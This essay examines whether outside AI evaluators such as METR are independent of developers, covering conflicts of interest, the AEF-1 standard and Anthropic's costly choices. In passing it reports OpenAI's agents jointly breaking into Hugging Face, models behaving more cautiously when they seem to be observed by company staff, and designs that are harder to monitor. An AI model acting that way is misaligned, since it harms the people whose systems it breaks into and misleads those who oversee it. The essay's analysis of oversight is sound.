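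Commercial evaluators often have other business with the developers whose models they test. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, which mainly sells training data, as the first outside company authorised to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that a developer could test its model once under the arrangement and then decide whether to share the results with governments. Developers could therefore disclose results selectively, much as they could after private testing on Arena. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive.

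### METR's donors

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, support from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. As of September 2026, it had recently announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

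In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's report, published in late August, described an attack that lasted several days and that hundreds of agents eventually joined. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, but METR charged no fee, so OpenAI could not withhold payment if it disliked the result.

METR accepts payment in kind. Developers give it many free tokens, which customers normally pay for, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR disclosed in a report quoted by NPR that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

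Evaluators funded by donations instead of by developers depend on their donors. In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed on X that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose charitable foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos, which said it had not checked the claim, cites a Forbes estimate that the holding was at most 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker closely linked to Moskovitz, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

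The size of such a stake matters more than who formally owns it. If a harsh safety report cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, a holder of 0.8 per cent would lose about $77 million, a little more than all of METR's new commitments in those six months. A foundation's staff would feel that loss as a smaller budget for grants. But METR's list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. (The list ends with "many others", so this doesn't settle the matter.)

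Bass's theory is also hard to test. It holds that the same fortune pays for both alarming news stories, which make AI look powerful and raise Anthropic's value, and reassuring safety reviews, so almost any METR report would fit it. Checking whether METR goes easier on Anthropic than on its competitors would be more informative. The evidence so far suggests that it does not, since METR said publicly in 2026 that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said it had not reached.

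### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down and proposed that developers host outside evaluators in their offices, so that others could verify the slowdown. Within days, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already had a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

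Later that month President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary and came in place of regulation. It doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor sees or what it may publish, so a company could keep the pledge while still controlling all four levers.

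On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices with company laptops and internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't block its reports but can require it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agreed with the removal.

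Working inside the company may give evaluators a new reason to be lenient. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who join the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, a few minutes of friendly conversation made no clear difference to bias, but sharing an office for months involves far more contact. METR disclosed that it already had some of these ties. It worked from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with employees of the companies.

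Chiodo nevertheless thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that expertise and repeatable tests matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Close access may also affect the measurements. Transluce found in August that models tend to answer a little more cautiously when the user appears to be an AI company's employee, and an evaluator using an Anthropic laptop could easily appear to be one.

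### What Anthropic cut from METR's report

The value of an evaluator's right to publish depends on what the company can remove. On 5 November METR published a study of whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The project was separate from the embedding agreement and began before it. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

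Access to Anthropic's unreleased models changed what METR's evaluators believed. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a large acceleration, and that one of its researchers had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

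Readers of the report saw less of the evidence than METR did. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

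The second reason is a good one if fast progress is dangerous. But both reasons justify cutting the same paragraphs, so readers can't tell from the redactions which one mattered more, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, had predicted in September that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Under the October agreement, METR can at least publicly dispute a cut.

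The report's alarming conclusion is only limited evidence of METR's independence. Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast, so Anthropic had less to fear from this finding than from, say, evidence that it had skipped a safeguard. METR's report on OpenAI's agents is better evidence, because break-ins by a company's agents don't attract investors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

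Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Most later coverage repeats two first-hand accounts: the researchers' open letter and posts, published on 8 October, and the reply from OpenAI's research leaders the next day.

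Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in the post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing.

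Wang's posts don't give OpenAI's stated reason for her dismissal. She warned that the remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. The joint letter addresses a possible complaint about her, saying that she notified an executive after accidentally clicking on a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The three researchers also denied leaking information to a news site about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

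In its reply, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. The company gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

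Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI had brought METR in and let it publish a damaging report, which a company trying to hide the incident would have avoided. About five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI fired its main contact with METR, who says he got no written reason. Both accounts may also be partly true, because a message that Korbak considered part of his job could have contained something that OpenAI's policy told him to keep internal.

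The effect on other employees depends very little on OpenAI's motive. Someone who doesn't know which of Korbak's messages got him into trouble will probably send METR fewer messages. A developer can therefore reduce an evaluator's access without changing a word of their agreement. (California's new protection for safety staff is of limited help to employees who don't know which rule they might break.)

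Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it announced the first group. That shows it kept its general plan to use outside assessors, but Korbak's worry was about METR in particular.

### A standard for independence

In late 2025, evaluators began to write down the conditions they should demand. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early users.

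The public knows how little time SecureBio had with Astra because SecureBio filled in the checklist. But the standard relies on disclosure, and the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that it requires too little. The table gives the wording of the main clauses on independence and the gaps he identifies in them, both taken from his *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

| Clause | Condition or question | Gap he identifies |
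|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a competing developer |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed relevant potential conflicts of interest | Ties to family, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3) | Disclosure of any stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator | The clause requires disclosure but doesn't bar the arrangement |
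| 2.4(5) | Whether staff on the evaluation work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time | Recent jobs, past consulting, pending job offers |

Evaluators can have ties to a developer without working for it at the time of the evaluation. One of the evaluators on METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, but that report's checklist doesn't mention his former job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to GPT-4o's system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. Medical journals and scientific societies usually ask about recent ties, and the journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

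The job talks are the most serious of these cases, because an offer that hasn't arrived yet gives the developer power over the verdict. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so his criticism applies more to the question evaluators are asked than to METR's candour. Clause 2.4 is worded generally and covers a pending job if the evaluator thinks it relevant. A specific question about pending jobs would remove that discretion and take almost no effort to add.

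An evaluator may also be partly controlled by a competitor of the developer it assesses. In November, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that one can't tell from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over the firm. If Anthropic still holds a stake, Goodfire would have a reason to be harsh on OpenAI, much as Cohere had a reason to scrutinize Arena. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment and accepted the risk. The public might have more to worry about if developers held stakes in one another's evaluators and each preferred not to criticize the others.

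He also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. In his made-up example, an evaluator worries that a lukewarm report will lose him both a job offer and the next invitation. The checklist can't help much with the invitation. Every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so disclosing that hope wouldn't distinguish one evaluator from another.

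Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the field as a whole. It describes how a few billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which manages a pooled fund that supports METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. He applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

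By that standard, the ties are a real problem. But they are weak evidence that any report was too lenient, and none of his examples identifies a finding that an evaluator softened. He says his point is about the structure and how it looks to the public. The oil comparison also leaves out that many of the donors and staff came to the field because they feared AI, so their shared bias could just as easily make them too alarmed. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even without excluding people with such ties.

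People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum responded to the first part by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1, which he criticized in detail in the second, published on 3 December. The Forum had already asked for more than AEF-1 requires in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under the letter's conditions, a developer shouldn't own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to break the condition on other business. The Forum also asks for access like that of senior risk staff, freedom to publish after a time-limited redaction process, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, but not employees who talk to them.

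More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions bind a developer only if it accepts them, and the letter says that someone should codify and enforce them.

### Which levers each proposal removes

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. If developers decide when an assessment is appropriate, they keep control over outside evaluators' access.

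*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. According to RockCyber's summary, the paper recommends the lowest level as the baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible. It identifies access to non-public information under secure conditions as the main difference between strong and weak assessments. Such a scale would stop a company from presenting a four-day test as equal to months of work inside its systems. It would also give developers a reason to grant access, because customers and regulators could see the lower grade if they withheld it. But evaluators need more from the developer for a high-grade audit than for tests run from outside, so their fear of losing access could grow with the grade.

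Contracts can reduce evaluators' fear of losing access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes agreements that cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, and it warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the result. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with one company. Suppose access is worth $2 million a year to an evaluator, and an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. If the evaluator hopes to stay another ten years, the report costs it $6 million on average. If rotation will end the work in two years, the cost is $1.2 million, and in the final months it is close to nothing.

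Rotating evaluators has limits. Gujarat's old system made plants change auditors after three years, and the auditors still reported false readings. With so few developers, an evaluator that leaves one company soon needs an invitation from another, and that company will have read its last report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* suggests written access terms that last several years and include the conditions for renewal. These would help as long as the developer couldn't end them early. The same framework also covers who controls the computing power, which matters for poorer countries. Kenya got its access for a joint government exercise on AI agents through the exercise, and it isn't clear from the public record that Kenya could have continued the tests alone.

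Kalkar and colleagues divide the design of a pooled fund into several problems, including how to collect the money, allocate it and select qualified evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie use the German TÜV associations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model for setting up trusted assessors before a disaster. A pool would change the incentives of a firm like Accenture much more than METR's, because METR already refuses money from companies and depends on them only for access and free tokens. A pool could pay for the tokens, and it would also reduce METR's reliance on a few rich donors.

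Governments can remove more of a developer's leverage over evaluators at once, because they can compel the company to give access. A draft EU regulation would let the European Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure and get any level of access that a developer gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The institute welcomes the draft partly because clear powers reduce the risk of long court fights over access. The AI Act still only recommends that developers hire outside evaluators.

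| Proposal, taken by itself | Money | Access | Publication | Future jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September pledge | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Anthropic's top tier | METR unpaid, but uses free tokens | Deep, at Anthropic's discretion | Free, apart from listed redactions | Unchanged |
| AEF-1 | Bars control by the developer | Sets expectations | Asks for openness about methods and terms | Asks only about current jobs |
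| Forum's open letter | Bars pay tied to findings | Deep, renewal not guaranteed | Free after limited redaction | Disclosure of conflicts |
| Audit levels | Unchanged | Makes shallow access visible | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Pooled fund | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Public inspectors with legal powers | Removed | Removed | Removed, apart from legal secrecy | Unchanged |

Public inspectors are the most independent evaluators, but they have their own incentives, as public choice theory predicts. A government that wants its national companies to win may not want to publish bad news about them. Laws can also end up favouring the companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, and a company that passes a weak audit can cite it in court.

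The prospect of a job at a developer is the hardest influence on evaluators to remove. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, which reduces the temptation for its own staff but doesn't match the shares that a developer can offer. A more direct measure would be a waiting period that bars anyone who assessed a company from working there for, say, two years. Some of the best candidates would then refuse to become evaluators, in a field that already can't find enough of them. A less restrictive rule would take staff off an assessment as soon as they start discussing a job with the company. In METR's study of Anthropic, that would have removed one person from the team.

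## Choices that cost the developer money

A costly choice counts against the self-interest model only if the cost exceeded any return the developer could reasonably have expected at the time. That return might be a better reputation, easier recruitment, fewer lawsuits or friendlier regulators, and companies seldom publish their estimates of it. Most of the cases below concern Anthropic, which has made several costly choices and discusses them often.

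### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which began using its model Claude in March 2025. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract and treat the company as a security threat unless it dropped those too by 5.01 pm on 27 February 2026, but Dario Amodei refused.

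Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic told an appeals court that the label would probably hurt its revenue and its standing with investors (So, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief*).

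Two courts have since ruled on the label, under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation as unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" its product, in the statute's sense, when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but they said the law concerns what Anthropic does, not why (myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A developer can therefore lose defence work over its choice of training signal, whatever its motive. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which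 the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

On the self-interested reading, Anthropic gave up the contract for publicity. Spider's Web reports that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store and gained a million users a day. If 2 per cent of them paid $20 a month for a year, each day of sign-ups would bring in $4.8 million, and 42 such days would match the contract's value. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion by April, according to Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, so the contract was worth at most about 2 per cent of a year's sales.

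Anthropic risked more from the designation than from losing the contract, though. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* that the designation "could be devastating for the company's bottom line", and Hegseth had threatened it before Amodei refused. Anthropic could not have counted on public support. By its own account, it had also been refusing for five months before the dispute became public, and during that time refusing won it no new users. Albergotti reports that the White House was looking for a way to calm things down until someone leaked a message in which Amodei had called Trump a petty dictator, for which Amodei apologised. A company managing the dispute for profit would hardly have put such an insult in writing.

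The refusal was also narrow. Claude continued to support American operations against Iran through the software company Palantir. Conviction seems to explain the two limits better than profit does, but fear of losing staff could have produced the same refusal. Anthropic's internal forecasts of lost sales and resignations from February would help distinguish between these motives.

### Models held back from sale

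In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but wouldn't sell it to the public. RTÉ's *Fail Safe* reports that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities within weeks. The company gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. In an October reply to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

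Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic would have faced lawsuits if paying customers had used Mythos for widespread hacking. In *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, a Mint columnist added that the model's power would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration. It is unclear whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity in April to serve Mythos to everyone. If it didn't, waiting cost it much less than Amodei suggests.

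Developers can still use models they withhold from customers. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release. Such a model justifies its cost by speeding up the developer's own research, and competitors can't study it.

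Sometimes someone other than the developer proposes the restraint. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to stop training new models. Others debated keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which would be cautious but could also be very profitable, because the companies could still sell products built on them.

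The sources are anonymous, and the article came out five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when talk of powerful secret models could benefit investors. But staff also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which a publicity department is unlikely to have planted. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". That claim will be properly tested when a competitor sells an equally strong model and Anthropic has to decide whether to follow.

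### Asking everyone to slow down

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The essay is weak evidence of motive, since a company loses little by asking for a delay that also binds its rivals.

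Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is better evidence, since the company did it alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continued, which recovers some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

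Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the strongest sceptical case. It points out that outsiders never saw the original November date, so they can't check the 14-day delay. Anthropic described the delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, then as leadership after the listing. The article accepts that the schedule really did change, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay.

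Another possible explanation is that Anthropic wants rules its competitors can't afford. The investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argues that rich industries usually get regulation written to suit themselves (The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026)). Amodei's proposed law would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, can bear that delay more easily than a company trying to catch up.

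Comparing public and private requests is a fair test of this charge, and Anthropic did badly on it in October. The draft bill it had shown Congress would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The requests in the November essay go much further. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

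His October reply listed several other choices that he called commercially costly.

| Choice | Cost he claims | Self-interested reading | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict biology filters | Annoyed biologists, whom rivals court with looser models | One attack could ruin the company | Whether the filters stay strict if a law caps liability |
| No sales to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost business | Keeps its technology from competitors | Whether it also turns away buyers that could never compete |
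| Support for chip export controls | Friction with partners it depends on | Starves Chinese rivals of chips | Whether it backs controls that raise its own costs |
| Support for California's SB 53 | Political hostility | A large firm can absorb the paperwork | Whether its private lobbying matches its public support |

The biology filters are the most convincing item. They annoy paying customers every day, and scientists joke about them, so they bring little glory.

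### What staff give up

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied whether scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, a question similar to whether people at AI companies would give up money for their principles. He used job offers to biologists who had finished their doctorates. The best scientists get both higher pay and more freedom, so comparing salaries across people hides the trade-off. Stern instead compared different offers to the same person. Employers that let researchers publish tended to offer less money, so those who accepted gave up pay for that freedom.

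The result concerns biologists, and the freedom to publish also builds a career, so their preference for it isn't purely idealistic. But the result explains how a developer can recover money it gives up on principle. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, and they accept 10 per cent less because they approve of its conduct. This saves the developer $100 million a year, half the value of the Pentagon contract. Amodei relies on this mechanism. In his second essay, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them, and says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Even an owner who cares only about money may have to behave well to keep employees who care about the company's conduct.

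Some employees have given up or risked shares in the AI developers they left. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have become his to keep, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). He still owned shares in OpenAI, and he gained attention from his post, which drew more than 115 million views. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared what racing would make it do later. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, believing that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

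Resignations are evidence about the people who leave. They also change the company, because the remaining staff are on average less worried or more attached to their shares.

Anthropic's founders have the most at stake. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Each held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a one-dollar rise in the share price adds about $243 million to a founder's holding, of which the founder would keep $49 million after giving away 80 per cent. The pledge weakens the idea that they want money for luxuries. But a founder who plans to give a fortune to good causes still wants it to be large, and a donor chooses the causes and gets the credit. Irrevocable gifts to charities that the founders don't control would be stronger evidence than a promise.

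### Structures meant to bind owners

Pledges bind only the people who make them, so some developers have written limits on owners into their legal structure. OpenAI began under the control of a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity, not to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with shares they were about to sell at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. The employees may have acted out of loyalty, alarm or interest in the sale. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't run the company without them. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit has owned about a quarter of a new company and appointed its directors.

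Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and a company can give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The founders hold a different class of shares with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

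So far the trust has mostly chosen directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings of Netflix in 2025. It has not publicly blocked a launch, and it did not publicly object when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This could mean that the trustees agreed, raised their concerns in private, or are weak. The prospectus warns investors that the mission may cost them returns, which protects the company in court even if the mission never does. Founders at other technology companies also hold extra votes, but they don't claim to need them for the good of humanity. Only a disagreement between the trustees and the founders over something expensive would show whether Anthropic's arrangement restrains anyone.

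### Do rules for knaves make knaves?

If some developers and many of their staff have real scruples, Hume's advice to treat everyone as a knave may do damage. Bruno Frey's *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) argues that money and threats add a reason to behave well but can also weaken the reasons people already had, especially when people feel controlled. Suppose a person's effort is the sum of an inner motive of 5 and any outside incentive. If the incentive cuts the inner motive to 2, a reward or fine of 1 lowers total effort from 5 to 3, and the incentive must exceed 3 to raise effort above its original level.

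Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51 per cent said yes. When the researchers offered yearly compensation as well, support fell to about 25 per cent. In Israel, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded six day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents came to treat lateness as something they could buy, and stayed high after the fine ended.

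The economist Samuel Bowles, who reviewed many such experiments, thinks the damage comes largely from what people take an incentive to mean. They may see a fine as a sign that the authority distrusts them, or as a price for doing wrong. Incentives can also support good motives if people understand their purpose. His example is Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which came with a publicity campaign and cut bag use by more than 90 per cent within weeks.

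Very few of these findings involve companies, which don't take offense as people do, and the sums in the experiments were small. Still, fines as small as California's look a lot like a price for violations. A laboratory experiment by Iris Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck suggests that moderate enforcement may work worst. People kept their agreements when enforcement was strong, and also when it was so weak that they had to rely on trust, but less often in between.

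One argument for stricter rules is that weak ones let the least scrupulous developers win business. Hours after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026)). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for surveillance. If careful developers lose business this way often enough, they shrink or become less careful. Enforcement can also protect good motives. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups contribute to a common fund over several rounds. Contributions fell when nobody could punish free riders and rose when players could, because people willing to contribute no longer expected others to exploit them.

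Both sides have evidence, and they are partly talking about different groups. Companies respond to payoffs, and a developer with good intentions has the most to gain from a penalty that stops its rivals undercutting it. Employees notice problems first, so their scruples are the most important to protect. A law could therefore threaten the company with fines large enough to affect its decisions and leave researchers free to use their judgement, including when they talk to outside evaluators. If a developer responded to such a law by policing its researchers' every message, the developer itself would crowd out their scruples.
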